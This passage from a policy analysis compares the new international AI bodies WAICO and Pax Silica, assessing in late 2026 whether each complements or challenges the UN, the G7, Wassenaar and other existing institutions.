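Guey and colleagues made three predictions so that others could check their interpretation:

1. The members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies.
2. The founding agreement would impose no test of values or political system.
3. Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

The list of signatories strongly supports the first prediction. None of the 37 named states belongs to the OECD, whereas a random selection of 37 from the UN's 193 members would include about seven OECD countries. The pattern has individual exceptions. Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil and Indonesia are candidates to join the OECD.

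Article 10 confirms the second prediction, which was easy to make because Ma had promised in July 2025 that any willing government could join. However, the Council's power to approve applications allows political refusals not mentioned in the treaty.

The overlap with GPAI is small, as predicted. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and have signed the WAICO agreement, and GPAI has listed a fourth signatory, Malaysia, as an invited member. This is weaker support for the prediction than it seems, because GPAI is also small. A random draw of 37 UN members would include about five of GPAI's 28 member countries on average, and three or fewer about one time in six.

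All three results concern WAICO's position, and they would look the same if it turned out to be mainly an aid program with a treaty attached. They are also poor evidence that its members form a bloc. Kazakhstan joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, a joint statement on trusted partnership in AI and economic security, three weeks before it signed in Shanghai, according to «Астана» телеарнасы's *Қазақстан AI Opportunity Partnership бастамасына қосылды* (2026).

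### What different observers think it is for

China's government presents WAICO as a remedy for unequal representation. Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, described AI governance as badly fragmented and developing countries as seriously underrepresented. WAICO adds another institution, so it can reduce fragmentation only if its members later align their positions in other institutions. The treaty is consistent with this approach, since it makes promoting convergence with the UN a function of WAICO.

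At the conference in Shanghai, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. The phrase is friendly, but it describes WAICO's origin and leaves open how it should relate to the UN. He addressed that relationship elsewhere in the speech, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table and adding, in DENIC's account, that states had now built that table in the Global Dialogue. He welcomed the new organization but reserved the main role for the UN.

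Others think China wants to use WAICO to influence the UN. Magliveras attributes this view to Arindrajit Basu, who wrote about China's AI diplomacy for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026. Guey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after considering three possibilities. WAICO could compete with the Western clubs by dropping their values test. It could complement the UN, though the two might also compete for developing countries' loyalty. They think WAICO best fits the third possibility, a coordinating body for the Global South that is more a caucus with a headquarters than a source of rival rules.

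WAICO's signatories and limited functions both fit the idea of a caucus, but it is less certain how useful a caucus would be to China. The signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and developing countries already coordinate there through the much larger Group of 77. WAICO could add a permanent staff that works only on AI, but its members might struggle to agree, because Brazil and Senegal could want stronger language on human rights than Iran or Belarus would accept.

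Some observers see WAICO as a direct challenge. China Economic Review, summarizing a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin, described an effort to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries and part of an alternative governance architecture. It compares this approach to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. He himself thinks the UN should have regulated AI, and he blames its failure to do so for the arrival of newcomers that will try to "usurp" the role.

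The signatories' reasons are more practical. Indonesia's government expects help with digital infrastructure, data centers and training, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). A Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help sell Russian technology abroad. Neither aim requires WAICO to write rules. These aims also suggest that WAICO may mostly put a shared name on training and infrastructure that China already offers to individual countries. Xi's 5,000 places are a national pledge, so a good test is whether the Council ever gets to decide who receives them.

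### The six criteria applied

WAICO has not adopted any rules yet, so no state has had to choose between obeying it and obeying another institution. This is compatible with reform, but only because WAICO has not been tested. Guey and colleagues were therefore too early in calling it competitive regime creation when they considered it as a competitor to the Western clubs, since that term requires rules that challenge an existing institution's.

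The founders' conduct toward the UN supports the reform interpretation. China invited the secretary-general to the signing and describes the UN as the main venue for global rules. Russia is helping to set up WAICO but, according to Klerk.ru, continues to promote its own positions in the Global Dialogue. The founders' conduct provides little evidence about the OECD or the Council of Europe, because China belongs to neither. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are the most useful countries to watch on this point. If they keep working in GPAI after WAICO opens, they are probably using WAICO as an addition, but if their officials stop attending, WAICO has started to replace GPAI for them.

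The evidence on blocked demands leans the other way. China's main complaint is that developing countries lack a voice. The UN was meeting that demand through the Global Dialogue while China kept building WAICO, which suggests that China wanted the organization for other reasons too. A defender could answer that developing countries also want training and equipment, which the dialogue does not provide. That is a fair point about capacity-building, but it does not explain why the same organization needs a role in governance rules.

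The founding text defers to the UN only loosely. After the signing, Russia's foreign ministry stated that WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum and assist its negotiations, according to the news site Rambler (2026). The treaty is vaguer. It gives WAICO the function of promoting "convergence", which could mean that members adjust their rules to the UN's or that the UN adopts what they have already agreed. IRENA, by contrast, has a duty to conform to UN policies. WAICO's general promise to cooperate with other international organizations doesn't place it below the OECD or the Council of Europe.

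The formal membership rules suggest reform. Entry is open, and a large group of newcomers could restrain the founders, as the United States and its allies did inside IRENA. If all 27 EU states joined the present 38 signatories, they would have 27 of 65 votes, enough to block any decision that required a two-thirds majority. China also extended an invitation to the European Commission in October, but Article 10 offers membership to states, so the EU itself could presumably be only a non-voting observer. No Western state has signed, however, and if only one side joins, the organization could come to resemble a closed one despite its open membership.

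It is too early to tell how WAICO will affect the resources of existing institutions. It has no agreed scale of contributions, and none of them is known to have lost staff or money to it. AI specialists are probably the scarce resource to watch, since small ministries may not have enough of them to cover Shanghai, Geneva and New York.

### Separate results for training, norms and standards

As of December 2026, the evidence supports a different result for each function:

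| Function | Main incumbents | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | UNESCO, ITU and other UN agencies | Complementary |
| Norms | UN bodies; OECD and Council of Europe | Contested reform toward the UN; unproven toward the others |
| Technical standards | ISO and ITU | Undecided, with the most potential for a counter-institution |

Capacity-building is the easiest case, because WAICO would fill a gap that the Western-led bodies have mostly left open. A training course in Shanghai takes nothing away from one that UNESCO runs. This assessment would change if China offered places or equipment only to states that backed its positions elsewhere. There is no evidence of that so far, and the numbers Xi promised are too small to win much loyalty.

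Whether WAICO's work on norms counts as reform depends largely on which incumbent it is compared with. If WAICO's members agree on a text and take it to the Global Dialogue, they will be pressing the UN to change while accepting that it has the final word, which is contested reform. They have already committed to human rights through UNESCO's recommendation, so a WAICO text that left rights out would be the first real sign of a conflict. Most signatories never took part in the OECD's work or the Council of Europe's convention, so they would not be abandoning either by writing something else. They could still make those texts less influential by giving other governments an alternative to cite.

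Technical standards deserve the closest attention, though they get much less than the speeches about global governance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already publishes standards for AI, and China takes part in that work. If WAICO encourages its members to use ISO's standards, it will strengthen ISO. If it promotes its own, members may find them expensive to abandon once they have built data centers and trained engineers around them. This could happen without a vote or treaty, through individual purchases on the platform that matches buyers with suppliers, where China would be by far the largest supplier.

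## Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on chips and AI supply

Pax Silica, which observers often contrast with WAICO, is based on a declaration of about 500 words rather than a treaty. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The US State Department coordinates the coalition.

In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), the signatories say they want to work together on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and frontier models. They hope to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate on investment security. They recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which is the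 closest the text comes to addressing export controls.

The declaration does not provide for a secretariat, voting, a budget or withdrawal. A government that lost interest could stop attending. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, considers this an advantage. He called Pax Silica an "action platform" and not "another international bureaucracy", according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*. Guey and colleagues counted five organizational features in other AI bodies. Pax Silica would have at most two of them, a published text and identifiable signatories.

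### How partners join

The United States offers membership and each government decides whether to accept. According to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (August 2026), the United States had offered like-minded states two documents, the declaration and a separate agreement on critical minerals. Lithuania's foreign ministry cleared both with five other ministries and recommended signing. The *Pax Silica Declaration* that Lithuania received is nearly identical to the 2025 version, so later partners accept the founders' text rather than negotiate their own.

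Nobody has published admission criteria. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained early on that the criteria were unclear, but noted that most of the first signatories control something AI developers need, such as Japan's chemicals and optics or Australia's minerals. When Norway joined, Helberg mentioned its minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*.

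The EU took months to decide whether to join. *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France called the initiative an attempt to colonize Europe, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join. The European Commission won over the doubters by establishing that the declaration was not legally binding and would not affect the EU's export controls or investment screening. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The EU was therefore worried about its supply from the United States as well as from China.

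Published counts of the signatories disagree. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave a total of 22 in June, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement and did not sign the declaration. The names in official notices and in the account by Tanner and colleagues produce a consistent list:

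| Date of signing | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January to early June 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | 14 |
| Around the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
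| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

The total of 25 matches the August count in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. It was still the confirmed total in early December, although Lithuania may have signed since.

### The June summit and the wider statement

The ten new signatories joined around the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The department also used the summit to gather support for a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) confirms that 35 countries and regions signed the joint statement.

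Signing the joint statement does not make a country a full partner. Estonia, for example, signed it but became only an observer in Pax Silica, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Reports that Pax Silica has 35 members confuse the two texts.

The joint statement is more about AI policy than the declaration. Its signatories commit to "pro-innovation" regulation and wider access to compute, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. They also agree to explore jointly exporting complete AI systems, including the networks these run on. Pax Silica could then compete directly with WAICO's matching of buyers and suppliers.

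### The fund and the Panama pilot

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Tanner and colleagues trace what they call the Pax Fund to an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chipmaking, so at least some of the money is not new.

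The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a cargo-tracking platform that Helberg announced in June. It would record the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and help them clear customs faster. The operator would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, then use AI to estimate each shipment's risk. Companies with trusted status would get quicker processing, and inspectors could concentrate on the rest. National customs authorities would still make the legal decisions.

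The platform would start with Panama's ports and customs authorities and, if that worked, expand to other Pax Silica economies. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for both stages. Tanner and colleagues say the call for bids opened on 1 July, while Bureaucracy Times says it opened on 12 August and closed eight days later. The public listing showed $0 in total funding, which may be a clerical matter. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no record of a winner.

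Even if the platform works, it will mainly help customs officers detect smuggling and false paperwork. A record of where a chip has traveled doesn't show how its owner uses it after installation.

### An inner group of ten

On 15 November 2026, ten of the partners signed a second declaration in San Francisco. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had all joined by February. Neither the EU nor any EU country signed.

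In the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten governments agreed on a broad definition of what they should protect together. It covers sensitive technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chains and one on security. The groups would be Pax Silica's first standing bodies, but the text still doesn't provide for a secretariat, voting rule or list of controlled goods.

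### Export controls are separate national law

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, three years before Pax Silica began, and in 2024 it tightened its controls on the equipment and software for making them. The Commerce Department enforces these controls under American law, and they can apply to a country whether or not it has joined Pax Silica.

The two policies still support each other. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The United States can write such a rule alone, but it is easier to enforce if the countries with the data centers share information and watch for front companies. Several likely locations for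 these data centers, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are Pax Silica partners. They have promised in general terms to cooperate on enforcement but have not agreed to any particular American rule.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older multilateral body in this field, dates from 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and each member applies the lists through its own laws. Decisions require consensus, so agreeing on new controls has become difficult since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands instead introduced their most important controls on chipmaking equipment nationally.

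Fourteen of the 24 countries in Pax Silica are also in Wassenaar. The other ten include Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so the United States can use Pax Silica to discuss technology security with important trading hubs outside Wassenaar. Pax Silica does not yet perform Wassenaar's central task, which is maintaining a control list. If its new working group on security wrote one, the partners would bypass Russia's veto in Wassenaar, and Pax Silica would become a counter-institution on export controls.

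### Which incumbent does it challenge?

Helberg told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were not suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He added that Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. He objects to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thinks encourages countries to pay for inefficient copies of one another's technology. Startmag, an Italian news site, reports that he prefers "innovation sovereignty" and warns of "synchronized mediocrity".

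The complaint about the G7 has had little effect. The United States assured the European Commission that Pax Silica complements the G7's work on raw materials, digital policy and economic security and is not meant to replace it. Five of the G7's seven countries have signed the declaration. France and Canada have not, but France belongs to the EU, which has signed, and Canada had guest status at the first summit.

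The complaint about the UN is more serious because it concerns the aims of AI policy. But Helberg's partners do not necessarily share his view. The EU evidently sees no contradiction between joining Pax Silica and taking part in the UN's Global Dialogue. Roberto Viola, the Commission official who signed Pax Silica for the EU in June, delivered the EU's statement at the Dialogue in Geneva about two weeks later. He supported an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

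### The six criteria applied to both bodies

The table compares WAICO and Pax Silica on the same evidence, mainly in relation to the UN.

| Criterion | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | None adopted, so no conflict yet | None binding, so no conflict yet |
| Founders' conduct | Public support for the UN's central role | Mixed: most founders remain active in the UN, while the US took part in the dialogue only at working level |
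| Blocked demand | China kept building after the UN began to meet its main demand | No known request that the UN refused |
| Founding text | Convergence with the UN is a function | No reference to the UN or any other institution |
| Membership | Formally open, subject to approval | By American offer, without published criteria |
| Resources | No known loss to incumbents | No known loss to incumbents |

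Pax Silica's lack of rules does not prove that it is a reform effort, just as WAICO's did not. Judged by founding text and membership, Pax Silica looks more like a counter-institution than WAICO does. The comparison of texts is slightly unfair, because a short political declaration has less reason than a treaty to mention other organizations. But WAICO's founders at least gave it a formal connection to the UN, and the State Department could easily have added a sentence on how Pax Silica relates to other organizations.

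There is also no sign that the United States asked the UN or the G20 to change before forming Pax Silica, so the evidence doesn't show that its demands were blocked. Helberg's claim that no grouping exists specifically to manage the AI economy may be true, but it is an argument for founding something new. By the same standard that counted against China, this suggests that Washington wanted its own coalition regardless of what existing institutions offered.

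As with WAICO, how to classify Pax Silica depends on the function. It complements the G7 on supply chains. It could come to bypass Wassenaar on export controls but has not done so. Its chief designer wants a counter-institution to the UN's compact on AI policy, but the partners have adopted no rule that contradicts the compact, and many still work through the UN. It would be premature to apply Morse and Keohane's term "competitive regime creation" to Pax Silica, as it was for WAICO.

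### Secure supply or an exclusive bloc?

The US government argues that dependence on one supplier lets that supplier coerce its customers, so trusted partners should build supply chains among themselves. The danger is real, since some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines in 2025 after China required licenses for exports of several rare earths. The US government also said at the launch that the initiative was not about isolating others, according to ANI (2025).

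Pax Silica has so far done little to make supply more secure. The $250 million is small beside the $40 billion of American AI chips that the EU is due to buy under its trade agreement with the United States, and nobody has shown that a mine, factory or port has opened because of it. The partners also remain exposed to decisions made in Washington. In June 2026, the month of the second summit, the United States used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, including users in allied countries. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a coalition that operates under rules the United States defines. Members may become more dependent on the United States as they reduce their dependence on China.

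China criticizes the coalition for restricting access to AI. After the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" or divide along ideological lines. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that Xi had made a related complaint in Shanghai in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

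Mao was right that the group is exclusive, since the United States chooses whom to invite. The claim about ideology is weaker, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, belong to the inner group of ten. Washington seems to select partners more for their resources, technology and political alignment than for their systems of government.

China's complaint about restrictions is mostly about American law, which would still prevent Chinese companies from freely buying the most advanced American chips if Pax Silica disappeared. The coalition's contribution has been to recruit help with enforcement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers saw it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. In December 2025, only one vague sentence supported that view. The San Francisco declaration makes it more plausible, and an agreed list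 of controlled technologies would largely confirm it.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica around the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. In between, it joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political leaders and technology executives that the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and has large mineral deposits, so it has good reasons to maintain friendly relations with all sides.

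Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO forbids countries from joining both. Kazakhstan has signed both, and the United States and China each accepted its signature, which is evidence against the idea that countries must already choose one side.

Kazakhstan is the only country that is both in Pax Silica and among the named signatories of WAICO. If membership in the two were unrelated, Pax Silica's 24 countries and WAICO's 37 named signatories would have between four and five countries in common on average, and the chance of an overlap of one or none would be only about 3%. The two groups are much more separate than their rules require, probably because the United States mainly invites friendly governments that can add to the supply chain, while WAICO appeals most to countries that want help.

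Kazakhstan can also easily remain in both Pax Silica and WAICO while membership requires so little of it. It is not among the ten governments that signed in San Francisco, and WAICO has no standards for it to adopt. Its position would be harder to maintain if a Chinese company wanted to rent advanced American chips in a Kazakh data center. The November rule targets such arrangements, and Kazakhstan's government would have to decide whether to help enforce it against China, its partner in WAICO.

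## Effects on the UN and Western-led AI bodies so far

It is hard to trace a change in one institution to the arrival of another, because many governments worked with old and new institutions at the same time in the summer of 2026. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica, then sent a deputy prime minister to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, and then signed the WAICO agreement. It is harder still because the institutions are so new. By December 2026, WAICO had barely begun to exist, Pax Silica was a year old, and the UN's AI bodies were about as new as their supposed rivals.

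### What the UN created

An advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023 recommended the UN's panel and dialogue in September 2024, and states promised to create both in the Global Digital Compact the same month. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

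*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the dialogue as a two-day meeting where governments and others share experience and discuss the panel's evidence but do not negotiate texts. The General Assembly added no money to the UN's regular budget for the dialogue, so it depends on voluntary contributions and the staff of existing agencies. The Assembly's members chose this weak financial basis almost a year before WAICO had a treaty.

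The panel's experts, who serve in a personal capacity, published a preliminary report of about 50 pages on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The experts warn that policymakers need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. They found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also describe countries as divided by who can influence how AI develops, as well as by who can use it.

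The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 July, the first day of the dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so about 30 of the 193 member states did not. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the points on which they saw agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four: AI can help development if countries build capacity, gaps in computing power and skills persist, human rights and children need protection throughout, and no government or company can govern AI alone. China and the EU could both accept all four, and the summary does not commit either of them to any action.

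The panel has a three-year term, but the dialogue is assured of only its New York session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to experts at a forum summarized by Tanner and colleagues. Guy Ryder, the UN under-secretary-general for policy, told delegates in Geneva that the dialogue could become "an annual place to come together". Unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue's mandate, the panel may still be writing reports after the meetings meant to discuss them have ended.

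### Signs of reinforcement

The UN's progress does little to support the theory that a rival forces an incumbent to take complaints seriously, because states had promised the panel and the dialogue ten months before China proposed WAICO. Spain and Costa Rica were also well into the negotiations by then. The proposal came exactly one month before the General Assembly adopted its resolution and might have hastened the last few weeks, but there is no evidence that it did.

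Chinese officials have consistently spoken in favor of the UN. In Geneva, China's industry minister called it the "primary channel" for global AI governance, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said much the same in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The minister did not mention WAICO, although the signing was only ten days away. He said China would help other countries through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, UN member states that coordinate their positions on the subject.

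China gave up nothing by making such statements, so the conduct of WAICO's other signatories is better evidence. At least 12 of the 37 named signatories, including China, spoke in the plenary sessions in Geneva, and Georgia sent its president. Algeria's minister described the UN as the most legitimate and inclusive platform, shortly before Algeria signed in Shanghai. None of these governments seems to have neglected the dialogue because of WAICO, at least before WAICO began operating.

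Guterres's trip to Shanghai helped both the new organization and the UN. His attendance at the signing gave the organization some of the UN's standing, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, welcomed his presence as a witness, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). Guterres could also promote the Global Dialogue to an audience in Shanghai. He had little to gain by staying away, because a secretary-general cannot approve or veto a treaty organization.

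The most practical sign of reinforcement is the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, a UN-supported program that links national training and research centers. It is separate from the similarly named Group of Friends. Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centers. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Senegal's minister spoke for the network in Geneva and listed centers in Brazil, China, Ethiopia and Kenya, which all later signed the WAICO agreement, and in Germany, India and Japan, which belong to Pax Silica. China can therefore offer training through both the UN and WAICO. Nobody has yet published figures on how many people the network trains, so it is unclear whether China's participation matters much.

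### A shared agenda that could help or hurt

Most groups other than governments put safety first in the more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN received before the dialogue. Governments preferred capacity-building, as does WAICO, which could take on work that the UN struggles to fund. Guterres told delegates that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and called public investment in capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

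More training could also make the UN's work better informed, because officials who learn in Shanghai to evaluate AI models can use that knowledge at the UN in New York. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said in Geneva that countries without the necessary skills and institutions can neither regulate AI effectively nor take a meaningful part in shaping global rules.

The same agenda gives governments a reason to spend their time on WAICO instead of the UN. The nongovernmental groups that put safety first have no role at WAICO, so if ministers moved their attention to Shanghai, the subjects under discussion would probably change and safety would have fewer advocates. This is still a prediction, since in 2026 the ministers went to Geneva.

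A proposed Global Fund for AI will be a useful test of whether WAICO takes money away from the UN. Guterres wants the fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe were among the governments that backed it in Geneva. WAICO may also accept voluntary contributions, so the two could ask the same donors for money. If China paid into both, it would be hard to argue that WAICO was depriving the UN of funding.

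### Signs of weakening

Some observers expect WAICO's members to agree on positions among themselves and then bring them to the UN. WAICO's Council did not exist in July, so it could not have done this then. But Zambia's ambassador read a joint statement for the Group of Friends that covered much more than training. The group urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law, probably with American export controls partly in mind. It also wanted AI developers to obey the data and security laws of every country where people use their products.

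Joint statements are normal at the UN. A European Commission official spoke for all 27 EU states in Geneva, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries. A shared position weakens the UN only if the states that hold it will no longer change it in response to what others say. The dialogue offers few chances to observe this because states don't negotiate there. It would be easier to see in the General Assembly, where they bargain over wording.

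Most evidence of duplication is within the UN itself. UN agencies counted 623 of their own AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 entities, and only 87 of these, about 14%, involve more than one entity. The others do not necessarily duplicate each other, since one agency may train judges and another farmers. Still, governments looking for help already have hundreds of separate offers to sort through. WAICO had no courses of its own in the summer of 2026, but any it offers would add to that number.

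Testing may be the next area of duplication. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. That would overlap with the network of AI safety institutes. The academy launched its initiative in Geneva at the AI for Good summit of the ITU, a UN agency. No safety institute is known to have left the network or reduced its work in it as a result.

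There is no sign yet that money has moved from the UN to either newcomer, and there is little evidence on whether attention has. Representatives from around 80 countries and international organizations attended the high-level meeting that China held in Shanghai later in July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That is at most half the number of countries represented at the UN dialogue in Geneva, and governments could attend both. The burden of attending both falls mainly on small ministries, which had to cover the dialogue and two other UN technology meetings in a single week before considering Shanghai.

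### What "dialogue of dialogues" means

Many speakers in Geneva complained that AI governance was fragmented. Thailand's minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to public trust in AI. Accounts of the response differ. DENIC reports that participants called for a "dialogue of dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as a proposal that came out of the meeting for the UN to link the many existing initiatives without becoming a regulator above them. In the official program, the phrase was just the title of the closing plenary.

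The organizers had therefore chosen the phrase before anyone spoke. The co-chairs' summary calls for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" but does not describe a new mechanism. Ryder hoped the UN could serve as a "reference point" for groups such as the G7 and G20. WAICO and Pax Silica could accept that modest role for the UN without changing anything they do.

The complaints are also poor evidence that WAICO and Pax Silica have done damage, because delegates would have had plenty of fragmentation to complain about without either body. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began and most of a year before the WAICO signing, though many of these are presumably national or private.

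Chatham House thinks linking initiatives could help countries outside the US-Chinese rivalry agree on terminology, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. It does not expect the UN to bind the United States or China, or to compete with Pax Silica or WAICO. If that is right, the UN's most useful work would be technical, and those two newer groups would harm it mainly by adopting incompatible definitions.

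### An overlap created inside the UN system

Four days before the dialogue opened, the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its chairs are Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. It has roughly 44 members, including several heads of state, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The members first met on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended, and made it their priority to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

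Closing that gap was also a main theme of the dialogue, and the ITU helped run the secretariats of both. DENIC points out that the commission's relationship to the scientific panel is unclear. The commission also has no representatives of civil society, so it could give large companies regular access to presidents without the critics they would meet at the dialogue.

It is less clear that the commission has done any harm. It is modeled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010, which has issued annual reports for years alongside other UN work. Executives may also be more willing to pay for internet connections if they have a seat on such a body. But if the dialogue struggles to attract company leaders in 2027, the commission will be a more likely cause than WAICO, which doesn't admit companies.

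### The United States and the dialogue

The United States did not force a vote on the resolution that created the dialogue, but it soon turned against the idea. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the dialogue in New York, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did not attend the launch. In February 2026 Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

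Yet the United States went to Geneva. DENIC writes that the US government rejects the dialogue, while Tanner and colleagues report that it took part at working level. Both can be right, because DENIC is describing US policy rather than attendance. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke in a session where most countries sent ministers. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. She proposed no task for the UN, but hoped that spreading American AI systems abroad would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy".

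CSIS predicted in 2025 that American opposition would substantially reduce the dialogue's relevance in the near term and leave an opening for China. More than 60 ministers still came, according to the civil-society project CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the UN's role indispensable in a keynote. But the dialogue's recommendations on frontier models will have limited force because the United States, which has by far the most AI computing power, has ruled out accepting global rules.

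This damage comes from a UN member, as does the planned American departure from UNESCO, the other agency that coordinates the dialogue's secretariat. Neither decision depended on WAICO, but they may have helped it by letting China present itself as the large power that still supports international institutions.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process also lost some political support in June 2026, when the G7 leaders left it out of their texts. Again, no outsider was responsible. The leaders met in Évian with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and adopted nine declarations. They called for stronger protection of children online and discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

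WAICO is an unlikely cause, since it had no treaty at the time and none of its signatories belongs to the G7. Pax Silica is a slightly more likely cause because it also deals with supply chains, but only three G7 countries (Japan, Britain and the United States) had joined it when the leaders met. A simpler explanation is that France, as host, had other priorities. It had already held its own summit of companies and governments in Paris in 2025.

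The process continued despite the omission, and in late July experts were still discussing how to get more companies to use its reporting framework. But reporting is voluntary, and companies have less reason to spend staff time on it if national leaders seem to have lost interest. The number of companies that file reports in 2027 would show whether the leaders' silence mattered.

### How to detect a change

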